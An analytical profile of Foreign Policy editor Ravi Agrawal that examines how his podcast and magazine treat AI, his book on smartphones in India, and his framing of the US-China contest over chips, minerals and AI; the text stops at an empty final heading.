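# Ravi Agrawal on artificial intelligence, India and the US-China technology race

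## Who is Ravi Agrawal, and how much of his work is about AI?

Ravi Agrawal is a journalist and the editor in chief of Foreign Policy, an American international affairs magazine. He also hosts FP Live, the magazine's video and podcast interview programme, and wrote "India Connected" (2018), a book about smartphones in India. He approaches artificial intelligence as a former reporter in India and an editor who covers states and their rivalries, especially the one between the United States and China. He is not an engineer or AI researcher. Most of his work on the subject consists of interviews he conducts, so identifying his own views takes some care.

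### From CNN to Foreign Policy

Agrawal was born in London in 1982 and moved to Calcutta (now Kolkata) when he was four. In *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy*, a 2026 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he traces his choice of journalism to the arrival of cable television in India in the early 1990s, which let his family watch CNN and the BBC at home. He reached Harvard a few days before 11 September 2001 and joined the student newspaper in his first semester. CNN hired him in 2006 for an entry-level job running the teleprompter.

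He stayed at the network for more than a decade and worked for it in three cities. In London he rose to producer and helped start *Connect the World*, a programme that followed the effects of one big story around the globe. In New York he was senior producer of *Fareed Zakaria GPS*, CNN's Sunday programme on world affairs, from 2011 to 2014 according to the encyclopaedia entry *Ravi Agrawal*, and shared in its Peabody Award. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that producing largely meant packaging what other journalists had gathered, and that he felt he had done too little reporting of his own. So in 2014 he went to New Delhi as bureau chief and spent about three years covering South Asia. Cheap smartphones were bringing hundreds of millions of Indians online in those years, and he made this the subject of his book.

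Foreign Policy hired Agrawal as managing editor in April 2018. In November 2020, the magazine announced his promotion to editor in chief and said his predecessor, Jonathan Tepperman, would become editor at large (Daily Excelsior, *Foreign Policy magazine names Ravi Agrawal as its Editor-in-Chief*).

In 2026, when asked what ties his work together, Agrawal named "the role of American power around the world", including its good and bad effects. That focus probably helps explain which AI stories get his attention. A dispute over chips between Washington and Beijing fits the theme, but a new result in machine learning fits only if it changes what some government can do.

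### What an editor in chief answers for

In Columbia Journalism Review's *Insider Outsider* (2026), Agrawal describes Foreign Policy as a nonpartisan magazine that relies on arguments by experts. It publishes policymakers, academics and practitioners alongside journalists. About half its subscribers are in the United States, and most of the rest are in other English-speaking countries, including India. He concedes that the subscription price is fairly high but defends it as a way to avoid depending on advertising or on traffic controlled by big technology companies' algorithms.

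An editor in chief decides what a magazine covers, whom it publishes and on what terms. Under Agrawal, the magazine has started newsletters on Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. In March 2026 it lifted its paywall for 48 hours on coverage of the war in Iran. He told Columbia Journalism Review that he cares less about a writer's ideology than about whether the writer has expertise, lived experience or deep study to draw on.

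An article in Foreign Policy is therefore poor evidence of its editor's opinions. Agrawal has given FP Live episodes to two of the magazine's columnists with contrasting views. Stephen Walt, a Harvard professor, argued that the United States increasingly acts like a rogue state, while Matthew Kroenig argued that a workable plan was emerging behind Donald Trump's capture of the Venezuelan president. The essays on AI that Agrawal has published likewise show what he and his staff thought readers should see, and are poor evidence of what he believes.

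### How an FP Live episode works

Agrawal launched the programme in 2022. It comes out roughly once a week, and episodes usually last between 25 and 50 minutes. He introduces the subject before each interview and often explains why he chose the guest. When he interviewed Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's former foreign minister, in 2025, he explained that the show often covered Iran but seldom featured Iranian leaders. Foreign Policy subscribers can watch the interviews live, and only they can send in questions.

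Many recent episodes also end with a short commentary by Agrawal alone, usually about other news. The segment appears in the episode notes from September 2025 as "One Thing" and had been renamed "Ravi's Read" by April 2026.

His introduction and closing commentary are evidence of his own views, while what a guest says is evidence of the guest's. His questions are harder to interpret. They show what he considers worth asking and may contain premises he accepts, but he also changes his manner to suit the guest. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that his job is to challenge the decisions of a prime minister or president, but to learn from a historian. He may therefore question a minister sharply out of professional duty, and a mild question to a scholar does not mean that he agrees. When a question comes from a subscriber, he has only partly chosen the topic.

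The episode of 8 October 2026, "Can America Stay Ahead of China on AI?", was about what exactly the two countries are racing for, according to Foreign Policy's notes. The guest was Matt Sheehan, who co-directs work on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Sheehan holds that Washington and Beijing define winning very differently, and he explains why American models are only months ahead. This theory of the AI race is Sheehan's, not Agrawal's. Agrawal's own commentary that week was about Latin America's swing to the right after the first round of Brazil's election.

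The few episodes in which Agrawal has no guest, or in which a colleague interviews him, are better evidence of his views because he is the one answering questions. In a 2023 "ask me anything" edition, listeners asked whether he thought generative AI and deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) were a significant risk for democracies, and Foreign Policy published his answer as a video clip.

### Four episodes in 140

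FP Live's episode lists give a rough measure of how much of the show is about AI. An episode counts as being about AI only if its title and description make AI the main subject. A passing mention or an AI article in the suggested reading is not enough. Episodes that appear in two lists count once. Specials, repeats and the few episodes that a colleague hosted are all included.

| Period | Episodes | Mainly about AI |
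|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to 7 March 2025 | 49 | 0 |
| April 2025 to early June 2026 | 80 | 2 |
| 2 September to 22 October 2026 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 140 | 4 |

That is about 3 percent. The first row combines two overlapping Foreign Policy lists, and the second uses a single long list, also from Foreign Policy. Only one of the 50 episodes in the long list from 12 September 2025 to 27 May 2026 is about AI.

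A looser rule that counts episodes partly about AI would add two, bringing the total to six, or about 4 percent. "Chip Wars in a Trump 2.0 World", from December 2024, was about semiconductors and touched on how the AI boom would affect the contest over them. "The Future of War", from mid-2025, covered drones and AI. The lists are also missing a few weeks in the spring of 2025 and a longer stretch from mid-June to the end of August 2026. At the usual pace, the summer gap would include about a dozen episodes. Even if four of them had been about AI, which would be far above the normal rate, the overall share would still be near 5 percent.

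Two of the eleven episodes in the last row are about AI. Agrawal's interest may be growing, but eleven episodes are too few to show a trend. The two AI episodes came out within two weeks of each other, and he recorded one of them, with the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, at a technology and AI forum that Foreign Policy held during the United Nations General Assembly.

War took up far more of the programme. Of the 50 episodes between September 2025 and May 2026, fifteen were about the Iran war or the approach to it, or used it as a starting point. After the United States and Israel struck Iran at the end of February, thirteen of the next seventeen episodes dealt with the war, on topics from the price of oil to daily life in Tehran. Eleven of the 50 titles include Trump's name, and four episodes were about Venezuela. The autumn of 2026 was more mixed, with episodes on Ukraine, the insurance business,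 Spain's quarrels with the White House and the World Bank's plans for jobs.

AI comes up even less in the parts of the programme where Agrawal speaks for himself. The episode notes give the subjects of about two dozen of his closing commentaries, and none is AI. Even the 2025 episode on whether the AI economy is a bubble ended with his thoughts on the first meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in six years. Agrawal is the main speaker in nine of the 140 episodes, either alone or answering audience questions. The descriptions of those nine don't mention AI, though they do mention NATO, Iran, Chinese soft power, Xi's view of the world and, after a trip to Kyiv in 2026, new drone technology that worried him.

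His essays also seem to be mostly about other subjects. The notes to episodes from 2025 and 2026 link to eight of them, including "Trump Has Peaked" and "Iran Could Be Trump's Greatest Failure", and none has AI in its title. The notes tend to link to essays related to that week's episode, so this sample is weak evidence by itself. AI also does not come up in his 2026 interviews with the Council on Foreign Relations and Columbia Journalism Review, where he talks at some length about the pressures on journalism and the closest topic he discusses is misinformation.

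Agrawal evidently thinks AI deserves space in his magazine, Foreign Policy, but he mostly leaves it to other people to write about. Under the two AI episodes of autumn 2026 alone, the magazine recommends six of its own pieces with AI in the title, on topics from regulation to China's rollout of the technology.

### The terms of the AI episodes

Two of the four AI episodes are about the race between the United States and China. "Can China Catch Up on AI?", from June 2025, was prompted by trade talks that had run into trouble over Chinese exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China dominates the processing of these metals. In this debate, "export controls" mainly means US government limits on selling advanced chips to China. Each country can therefore withhold something that the other's technology industry needs.

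Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy, as distinct from its invention. Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer, argued on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work throughout its economy. On that view, a country could be months behind in developing models and still win the race.

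## What has he argued about India as a technology power?

Agrawal's main argument about India and technology, made in "India Connected", is that cheap smartphones changed India far more than they changed rich countries, because the phone was most Indians' first computer. He has returned to the subject since, mostly while writing about Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. Direct statements by him about Indian AI are hard to find.

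### Why the phone came first

Agrawal made this argument in an early 2019 Chicago Council on Global Affairs podcast, *What Happens When a Billion Indians Finally Get Online?* In 2000, he said, most Americans had both a personal computer and a telephone landline, and could get online by connecting the two. Only about 2 percent of Indians had a computer and 3 percent a landline. Americans then moved in steps from dial-up to broadband, Wi-Fi and mobile data, and he told BuzzFeed News that the changes the smartphone brought to the West were "incremental." Most Indians skipped straight to mobile data.

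Price was the first obstacle. With import duties, a new iPhone cost $1,300 or more in India, close to what a typical Indian earned in a year. But Indian and Chinese companies sold phones for $50 to $200, and poorer families would save for one because it was also their first camera, radio and music player. They bought data in small prepaid amounts, perhaps 200 rupees at a time. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, Agrawal said prepayment let customers switch networks at any time and saved companies from having to chase unpaid bills.

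Data then became almost free in late 2016, when Mukesh Ambani, India's richest man, launched a mobile network called Jio and gave away its data for the first six months. By the end of that time, Jio had more than 100 million customers and some of its competitors were bankrupt, according to *The transformative rise of the smartphone in India* (Balch, 2019), a New Statesman review of Agrawal's book.

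Agrawal gives the Indian state little credit for the spread of mobile internet. He told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that protectionism had held back landlines and computers in the 1970s and 1980s, and that one of the best things the government did about mobile internet was "to largely get out of the way".

Agrawal (2018) wrote in *India Connected* that 465 million Indians were online in 2017. The Carnegie Endowment's announcement of a book talk in Washington, *India Connected* (2018), gave forecasts for 2020 and 2025.

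| Year | Indians online | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 million | Agrawal |
| 2010 | about 100 million | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
| 2015 | about 300 million | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
| 2017 | 465 million | Agrawal |
| 2018 | about 560 million | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
| 2020 (forecast) | more than 700 million | Carnegie Endowment |
| 2025 (forecast) | more than 1 billion | Carnegie Endowment |

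Agrawal often said that three Indians came online every second. That is about 95 million a year, which matches the rise from 2017 to 2018. At that pace India would have had about 750 million users in 2020 and 1.2 billion in 2025, so the forecasts were already based on some slowing. On the podcast he was even more cautious, expecting 800 million by 2025, "maybe even a billion".

These were his safest predictions, since they depended on little more than phones and data staying cheap. How people would use the internet and how the government would respond were much harder to foresee.

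### A village trainer and a tutor

*India Connected* opens in Rajasthan, in the north-west, with a village woman named Phoolwati. She worked for Google as an "internet saathi", or internet companion, and cycled between villages to teach other women how to use the web. Agrawal describes one visit where an old woman told her not to waste their time, because nobody there could read. Phoolwati held up her phone and invited the women to ask it anything. One asked in Hindi to see the Taj Mahal, which none of them had ever seen, and a video appeared.

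More than 250 million Indians could not read at the time, so an internet that required typing was of little use to them. Speech recognition, a form of AI, removed that obstacle. Agrawal expected the biggest change among these people and told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that this was good whatever else happened.

A demonstration by a Google trainer is weak evidence for such a large hope, because it shows that a woman who cannot read can find a video, but not that she will earn more or that her daughters will stay in school longer. A reviewer of *India Connected* in Asian Review of Books remarked that some of the loudest advocates of smartphones for development were companies that stood to gain from them. The novelist Amitav Ghosh (2018), who has known Agrawal since his student days, pointed to a less cheerful scene early in the book, when Agrawal moves from Rajasthan to a village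 in Gujarat that had banned smartphones for young girls.

Agrawal's second big hope was for jobs. Abdul Wahid, the 25-year-old son of a man who ran a small roadside restaurant in Kolkata, used his phone to learn English and start a tutoring company called Is It Possible. Agrawal contrasts stories like Wahid's with a severe shortage of work. In 2015 the state of Uttar Pradesh advertised 368 jobs for office helpers, who fetch tea and files for $150 to $250 a month, and 2.3 million people applied, some with doctorates. Agrawal cites an estimate that India needed a million new jobs every month to keep up with the number of young people entering the workforce.

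On the podcast, Agrawal mentioned that the ride-hailing app Uber had created more than half a million jobs in India in a few years, and that its Indian competitor Ola claimed to have created a million. Even if both figures are right, and no driver worked for both companies or gave up another job, the total is only about the number of jobs India needed every six weeks. Agrawal also acknowledged that the smartphone might destroy jobs in the long run.

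### Rumours and blackouts

In May 2017 a rumour that strangers were abducting children spread over WhatsApp in the eastern state of Jharkhand, though the police had no reports of abductions. Mobs killed seven men in separate attacks, and video of the violence also spread over WhatsApp.

Agrawal's explanation is that Americans had two decades to get used to false information online, starting with chain emails in the 1990s, while Indians went through all of it in a year or two. He wanted a national media literacy campaign, like those that teach drivers to wear seat belts, and he thought companies like Samsung and Jio should help because they were flooding the country with cheap phones and data. In *Ravi Agrawal: Karmic Connection*, an October 2018 interview with the Indian magazine Open, he said that he was "deeply worried about fake news" and did not think Indians were really looking for a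 solution.

His best reporting on the government's role comes from Kashmir, the disputed region in the far north. He went to its capital, Srinagar, in July 2017 to find out how a government switches off the internet. The owner of a local internet provider, whom he calls Mr. F, told him it was simple. The police phoned, and Mr. F had his chief engineer block data for every customer. The other providers in the state, about a dozen in all, did the same. A written order might follow, but only as a formality.

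The longest of these blackouts began after the army killed Burhan Wani, a 22-year-old militant with a large social media following, on 8 July 2016. Protests followed, and pictures of the police response spread on WhatsApp and Facebook. Agrawal writes in *The inside story of how India shuts down the internet in Kashmir*, an excerpt from the book, that Kashmir's 13 million people had almost no internet from 9 July until nearly the end of the year. Mr. F lost 40 percent of his business. In April 2017 another order banned 22 social media sites. Some Kashmiris got around it with virtual private networks, which disguise where traffic is going, but these were so slow that people could hardly send a picture, and Mr. F thought the ban had largely worked.

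The account of the phone calls comes from a single anonymous businessman with reasons to resent the government. But Agrawal also looked through Mr. F's binder of official orders, including one from June 2016 that required providers to block four web addresses and keep the letter confidential.

Agrawal told Open magazine that India needed a written procedure for internet shutdowns: "who makes the call and why, and how is it justified?" He did not call for an end to all shutdowns. He was also struck by how little other Indians seemed to care. He said it would be national news if the government cut off Khan Market, an expensive shopping district in Delhi.

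### What the reviewers thought

Most reviewers liked the reporting, but several complained that it did not add up to an argument. The Book Review, an Indian journal, found that Agrawal offered glimpses of a transformation without a thesis about how to understand it. Suchismita Chattopadhyay, an anthropologist writing for Scroll.in, thought the book tried to cover too much. She asked how Agrawal could suggest that the smartphone might be "India's great equaliser" when the next chapter described men punishing women for using one. She also pointed out that he named the wrong state for a scandal over politicians watching pornography. Balch found the chapters formulaic, with people who often felt "more like props", and could not tell how Agrawal felt about the changes he described.

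Agrawal's thesis, which Chattopadhyay found stated clearly only at the end of the book, is that the smartphone is a catalyst that speeds up changes already under way. This fits the evidence Agrawal collected. For example, a woman may use a dating app to find a husband her parents did not choose and still check his horoscope. But a catalyst could speed up almost any change, so the thesis does not predict whether India will become more equal or less, or freer or more closely policed. It is also hard to imagine what evidence would count against it.

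Agrawal's favourite comparison is between the smartphone in India and the car in 20th-century America, which gave young people private space and a sense of freedom but also killed people before governments taught them to drive safely. The Asian Review of Books preferred a comparison with air-conditioning, which helped the American South catch up with richer regions. By that comparison, the smartphone matters most in poor villages, where voice search lets people who cannot read take part in more of the economy. The air-conditioning comparison is more useful because researchers could check whether those villages catch up.

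Agrawal's own view is also uncertain in his interviews about the book. In October 2018 he told Open magazine that its entire second half had "a very worried tone". A few months later, on a Chicago Council on Global Affairs podcast, he said he was "very positive" on balance. He also gave different answers about whether phones would help with what he calls India's "low-trust" society, in which people and businesses rely on their own communities because they expect strangers and institutions to let them down. He told Open that it could go either way, and mentioned fake news as a reason it might get worse. On the podcast he was more hopeful, saying that people who grew up with maps and alarms on their phones might become more punctual and reliable.

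### Two predictions that can be checked

Later events supported Agrawal's worry about shutdowns. According to Human Rights Watch, India shut down the internet more often than any other country from 2018 on. The group calls shutdowns a default policing tactic, which the authorities have used even to stop cheating in school exams. Kashmir had another shutdown from 2019 to 2021, longer than the one Agrawal wrote about. In 2023 India had the most shutdowns for the sixth year in a row. Scroll.in reported in February 2025 that India no longer ranked first but was still among the worst offenders. Agrawal had expected something like this, saying in 2019 that the Indian state was becoming more heavy-handed online and probably looked at China's powers over the internet "with some envy".

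Digital payments in India have fared better than Agrawal might have expected. In his talk at the University of Pennsylvania, he said that Indians paid for 70 percent of Uber rides in cash because they did not trust credit cards. By April 2024 he was reporting that the Unified Payments Interface, a government-run instant payment system, handled three-quarters of all non-cash retail transactions. That figure excludes cash, so it doesn't show how much Indians have stopped using it. But many people who distrusted cards have evidently come to trust phone payments.

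### The state catches up

The payments figure comes from *The New Idea of India*, Agrawal's essay on politics for Foreign Policy's issue on India before the 2024 election. He argues that Modi and his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) are replacing the secular, liberal India of its first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, with one that is Hindu-first, less liberal and more confident, and that they can do so because many voters want it. He discussed the same shift with a colleague in Lester's *Why Modi Is So Popular*.

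Agrawal devotes about two paragraphs to technology. He still calls the spread of the internet the "most transformative force in the country" and still thinks the government had little to do with the boom, but he says the government has since made good use of the internet. India now has what specialists call digital public infrastructure, meaning state-backed systems for identity, payments and data that others can build on. Its foundation is Aadhaar, a national identity system based on fingerprints and other biometric data. The state can now pay subsidies directly to people it can identify who have bank accounts, bypassing officials who might keep some of the money. Agrawal writes that this has saved billions of dollars, though he gives no source for the figure.

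He had been more critical of Aadhaar in 2018. He complained to Open magazine that activists talked about its data breaches and ignored its benefits, while the government would not admit to any weakness. "There's no shame in admitting that a system has problems," he said. The 2024 essay mentions the system's benefits but none of those problems, although it notes that India had shut down the internet more than any other country in the previous decade.

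Other parts of the essay bear on India's prospects as a technology power, though Agrawal does not present them that way. Technology companies are doing well in the richer south, where the BJP is much less popular and politicians resent that the region's taxes subsidise the north. Private companies have been reluctant to invest more, partly because they suspect Modi of favouring a few businessmen, including Jio's owner, Ambani. Agrawal thinks India will take the best deal it can get abroad, as it did when it bought cheap Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine.

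### India and AI

The essay does not mention AI. Agrawal also does not seem to have made any well-known statement about Indian AI models, chips or rules, or about how AI will affect Indian jobs, though he may have discussed these topics on a panel or asked a guest about them.

In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI and the first in a developing country. World leaders, researchers and the heads of large companies attended. China sent a smaller delegation than it had to the previous summit, in Paris, and kept a lower profile, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Modi wanted the emerging rules for AI to reflect the priorities of developing countries, and presented India as an alternative "pole" to the leading powers, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *India's Global AI Summit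 Taps into Ambition, Anxiety*. India had neither America's AI companies nor China's know-how and rare earths, as the Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026) pointed out. It announced a national pool of 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, with 20,000 more to come. The large investments came from foreign companies. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* lists pledges of $15 billion over five years from Google and $17.5 billion over four from Microsoft. The United States endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration and offered to sell other countries American chips, cloud services and models. Brookings (2026) saw the agenda shift from AI safety to the spread of AI and its use in development.

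FP Live had no episode about the summit, which is a little surprising because the plan resembles the story Agrawal told in 2018. Foreign and private companies supplied most of the smartphone boom, the state built useful services on top of it, and India gained from technology it had not invented. Google and Microsoft could play a similar part in AI. But Indians could choose between Chinese, Korean and Indian phones, while very few companies make advanced AI chips and governments restrict who may buy them, so India has less choice. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China either.

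India moved closer to the United States in November 2026, when it joined an American-led agreement to secure the supply chains behind AI, covering semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Agrawal had argued in his 2024 essay that closer ties would benefit Washington even if India never helped the United States in a conflict over Taiwan, because just keeping New Delhi from growing closer to Beijing would count as a win.

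## How does he present the contest between the United States and China?

Agrawal presents the contest mainly as a struggle between two governments over the physical goods that AI depends on, and he usually starts by asking who is ahead. Most of the evidence comes from four FP Live conversations, with Paul Scharre on chips in 2023, Jared Cohen and George Lee on China's chances of catching up in June 2025, Gracelin Baskaran on critical minerals in December 2025, and Matt Sheehan on the two countries' aims in October 2026. Only the conversation with Sheehan starts from doubt about what winning would mean.

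### Scharre on chips

In July 2023, Agrawal interviewed Scharre about his lead essay in Foreign Policy's Summer 2023 issue on AI. Scharre is the director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and used to work on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon. When Foreign Policy announced the interview, it complained that most public discussion of AI was about productivity and jobs, although "the race to dominate technology" was a primary geopolitical concern. It asked who will win the AI race and what the race means for critical minerals and mining, and for trade, sanctions and competition between great powers.

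The magazine's staff may have written the announcement, but Agrawal probably wrote the letter that introduced the issue, and it starts from the same complaint about jobs. It then explains that advanced AI needs vast amounts of computing power, which requires the best semiconductors, and that only a few companies and countries can supply them. In the letter, Foreign Policy put Taiwan's share of the world's high-end chips at nearly 90 percent and gave this as part of the reason Washington and Beijing can't settle their dispute over the island. But Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, decades before the island had a chip industry, so chips explain much less about the dispute than about how damaging a war there would be.

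Scharre argues that governments can manage the spread of powerful AI roughly as they managed the spread of nuclear weapons, by controlling access to the hardware. The comparison works well for chipmaking, which, like uranium enrichment, takes rare equipment and happens in few places. Customs officers can also stop a shipment of processors. The comparison works less well for a finished model, because it is a file that anyone can copy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI let anyone download the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which are the numbers it learned in training and all that someone with the hardware needs to run it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so hardware controls can slow countries that want to build the best models but do little to keep an existing open model from anyone.

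### From ore to model

The four conversations depend on the same supply chain, which has four links.

The first is minerals. China does about 60 percent of the world's rare earth mining and 90 percent of the refining, according to International Energy Agency estimates cited by The Wire China. The refining figure matters more because companies almost always send minerals mined elsewhere to China for refining and processing, according to TIME (2026), so a new mine in Australia or California doesn't end the dependence by itself. Chips are mostly silicon, which is not a rare earth, but the industry needs other Chinese materials. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* how Chinese curbs on gallium, germanium, graphite, tungsten and rare earth magnets affect chipmaking.

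American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. This gives Washington leverage over China. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A provision called the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to some goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology.

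Computing power, or "compute", requires large numbers of chips, as well as buildings and electricity. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent. A company with more compute can train larger models and answer more customers' requests, which Kahl considers a bigger American advantage than the models themselves.

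China can therefore restrict supplies at the start of the chain, and the United States can do so in the middle. China's pressure works faster, because a factory without magnets has to stop once its stock runs out, whereas a Chinese laboratory without new Nvidia chips still has its old ones and falls behind gradually. Both kinds of pressure weaken with use, because they give the other side a reason to find another supplier.

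### A great game with a sponsor

Agrawal called the contest a new great game, with AI supremacy as the prize, in his introduction to "Can China Catch Up on AI?", an interview with Cohen and Lee of the bank Goldman Sachs on 13 June 2025. By then both governments were putting pressure on each other. China had put controls on rare earths that spring, and TIME reports that its shipments of magnets fell by 74 percent. Trade talks were still stuck over the issue on the day of the interview.

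This is the clearest statement of his own framing in any of the four episodes, and it combines two different ideas. The original Great Game was the rivalry between Britain and Russia for influence in Central Asia in the 19th century. It lasted for decades without a winner, and the harm fell mostly on the countries in between. But describing supremacy as a prize suggests a contest that ends with one winner. *The Scramble for Critical Minerals*, a collection of Foreign Policy articles, uses a similar image when it calls the hunt for minerals "this century's great green game".

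Cohen also calls the contest a race, but his own account is more complicated than a competition for a prize. In *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China*, a February 2026 essay for TIME, he wrote that the technology race was speeding up even as trade tensions had eased and both governments had relaxed their controls on chips and rare earths.

The episode belongs to a series sponsored by the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, whose leaders, Cohen and Lee, were the series' experts. Their bank also has a commercial interest in how much people invest in AI. Their analysis may still be right, and Agrawal's introduction is still evidence of how he talks about the subject. But the choice of topic and guests is weaker evidence of his editorial judgement than it would be in an ordinary episode. The sponsorship also makes the programme's interest in AI look smaller, since this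 is one of only four AI episodes among the 140 counted above.

### Baskaran on minerals

Less than six months later, on 3 December 2025, Agrawal returned to the first link in the chain in an episode with Baskaran, who directs the critical minerals programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Over that year, the United States and China had used their leverage against each other and then exchanged concessions.

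In the summer, Washington let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip it had recently blocked. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, this was part of a deal in which China agreed to loosen its limits on rare earths. In October Beijing announced much wider controls, which would have applied to goods that foreign companies made outside China with Chinese rare earths. TIME describes these controls as a copy of the American foreign direct product rule. Trump and Xi met on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China put off the new controls for a year, according to Chatham House's *Trump's Asia tour moved to counter China's critical minerals dominance* (2025). The Wire China reports that the United States lowered tariffs and postponed an expansion of its trade blacklist that would have hit thousands of Chinese companies.

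Baskaran's central point is that almost all of these minerals pass through China before they reach a phone, a car or a fighter jet. She made it again in June 2026 on One Decision's *The Critical Minerals Race*, explaining how China came to dominate rare earth production. The argument is strong for magnets, because there is little capacity outside China, but weaker for critical minerals as a whole, because the American list has about 60 of them and China's share varies widely among them.

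A companion article appeared under Agrawal's name, which shows that he thought the subject merited an article as well as an interview, though Foreign Policy often turns FP Live interviews into articles with the host's byline. The magazine has covered minerals heavily since. Its December report *Trump's AI Mineral Hunt Goes Global* (2025) connected the administration's policies on China, Ukraine and Greenland to the raw materials behind powerful technologies. Axios' *Trump scrambles for minerals to break dependence on China* (2025) made much the same case a month earlier, so this interpretation was common in Washington that autumn and did not originate with Agrawal.

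The bargains of 2025 suggest that AI supremacy was not Washington's overriding goal, because it let China buy better chips in order to get magnets for American car factories. One can reply that the United States also needs magnets for its weapons and had no choice, and that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip. Even so, Washington treated AI as one of several interests it was prepared to trade.

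The levers have also weakened somewhat. By May 2026, China was building up its own chip industry and rejecting even the Nvidia chips Washington had approved for export, according to ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap*. The United States has signed minerals agreements with Australia and several Asian countries, and Chatham House thinks there is now real money behind them. But refineries take years to build, and ChinaTalk thinks China has made better use of the pause.

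### Racing for what?

In its notes to the Sheehan episode, Foreign Policy called it "well known" that Washington is reluctant to regulate AI partly because it wants to stay ahead of China. Sheehan thinks the two countries define winning differently, which raises the question of what staying ahead would mean.

The Trump administration speaks confidently of a US lead over China in AI. On Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), host Ryan Hass played clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling China second and "trailing substantially", and of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum declaring that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Hass said the administration often uses this language to explain why it wants more energy production and less regulation of AI companies.

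Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, thinks the word "race" hardly fits. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a New York Times podcast from May 2026, he argued that the two countries have very different goals. American companies are trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything. China is putting more effort into efficiency, open models and widespread adoption. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, likewise treats the race to superintelligence as a story that American technology leaders and their supporters in government tell.

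This objection has two problems. First, different strategies can serve the same goal. *Sharper* (2026), from Scharre's think tank CNAS, agrees that the two countries follow "dramatically different strategies" but describes both as bids for global leadership. If that is right, they are still racing. Second, China may not have freely chosen its strategy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it partly to Beijing's policies and partly to constraints on the industry. A company that can't buy enough chips will naturally care about efficiency, and it might pursue AGI more eagerly if it had more chips.

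In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre keep the word "race" but count at least five of them, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that other countries use. This is more useful than arguing about whether there is one race, because being first matters much more in some of these than in others. A country that can find flaws in software months before its rival has a real advantage, but American hospitals are no worse off if Chinese hospitals make good use of AI.

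Some critics are more concerned with how the word "race" affects policy than with whether it is accurate. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and writer, said in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the usual argument against slowing down, that China would carry on and win, is "complete BS". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compare the alarm over the Chinese model DeepSeek in January 2025 with the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, and argue that the preoccupation with who is winning keeps people from asking basic questions.

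Agrawal has also published articles on whether the two countries can cooperate on AI. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Scott Singer (2026), who runs Carnegie's China AI programme with Sheehan, argued in Foreign Policy that they can do so without trusting each other or agreeing on much. A week later, the magazine's deputy editor, Palmer (2026), was much more pessimistic in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, arguing that the two leaders have fundamentally different ideas about the technology. So a difference in aims doesn't automatically make the rivalry safer, because it may remove a reason to race but also make it harder to agree on rules.

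### Has he changed his mind?

In June 2025 Agrawal spoke of supremacy as a prize, and in October 2026 his programme was about what the United States and China were racing for. There is little evidence that he became more sceptical of the AI race in between.

Agrawal's magazine had already raised the sceptical question in 2023, when the letter introducing its Summer issue said that whether the United States would stay ahead of China on AI "might be the wrong question". The letter credited this view to two Carnegie scholars, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan, who wanted policymakers to work instead on reducing the risk of catastrophic AI accidents between the two countries. It also praised Scharre's essay for laying out a strategy for winning the race. If Agrawal wrote the letter, he introduced both views without choosing between them.

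Three years later, Sheehan brought his doubt about the race to FP Live. The episode's title, "Can America Stay Ahead of China on AI?", is almost word for word the question he had suggested might be the wrong one. The suggested reading also includes "America Can Regulate AI—and Still Win the AI Race" by Fareed Zakaria, for whom Agrawal worked at CNN. That title presupposes that there is a race to win.

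A different guest is therefore the better explanation. Agrawal's decision to invite Sheehan is some evidence that his own view changed, and he may well have found the argument convincing. An essay or closing commentary rejecting the idea of a race would be much stronger evidence, but he doesn't seem to have produced one. Sheehan himself still uses the word "race". Three weeks before the episode, he and Julian Gewirtz published an essay in TIME titled *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026). They wrote that neither country was ready to slow down but that the two still had plenty to discuss.

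### How many months?

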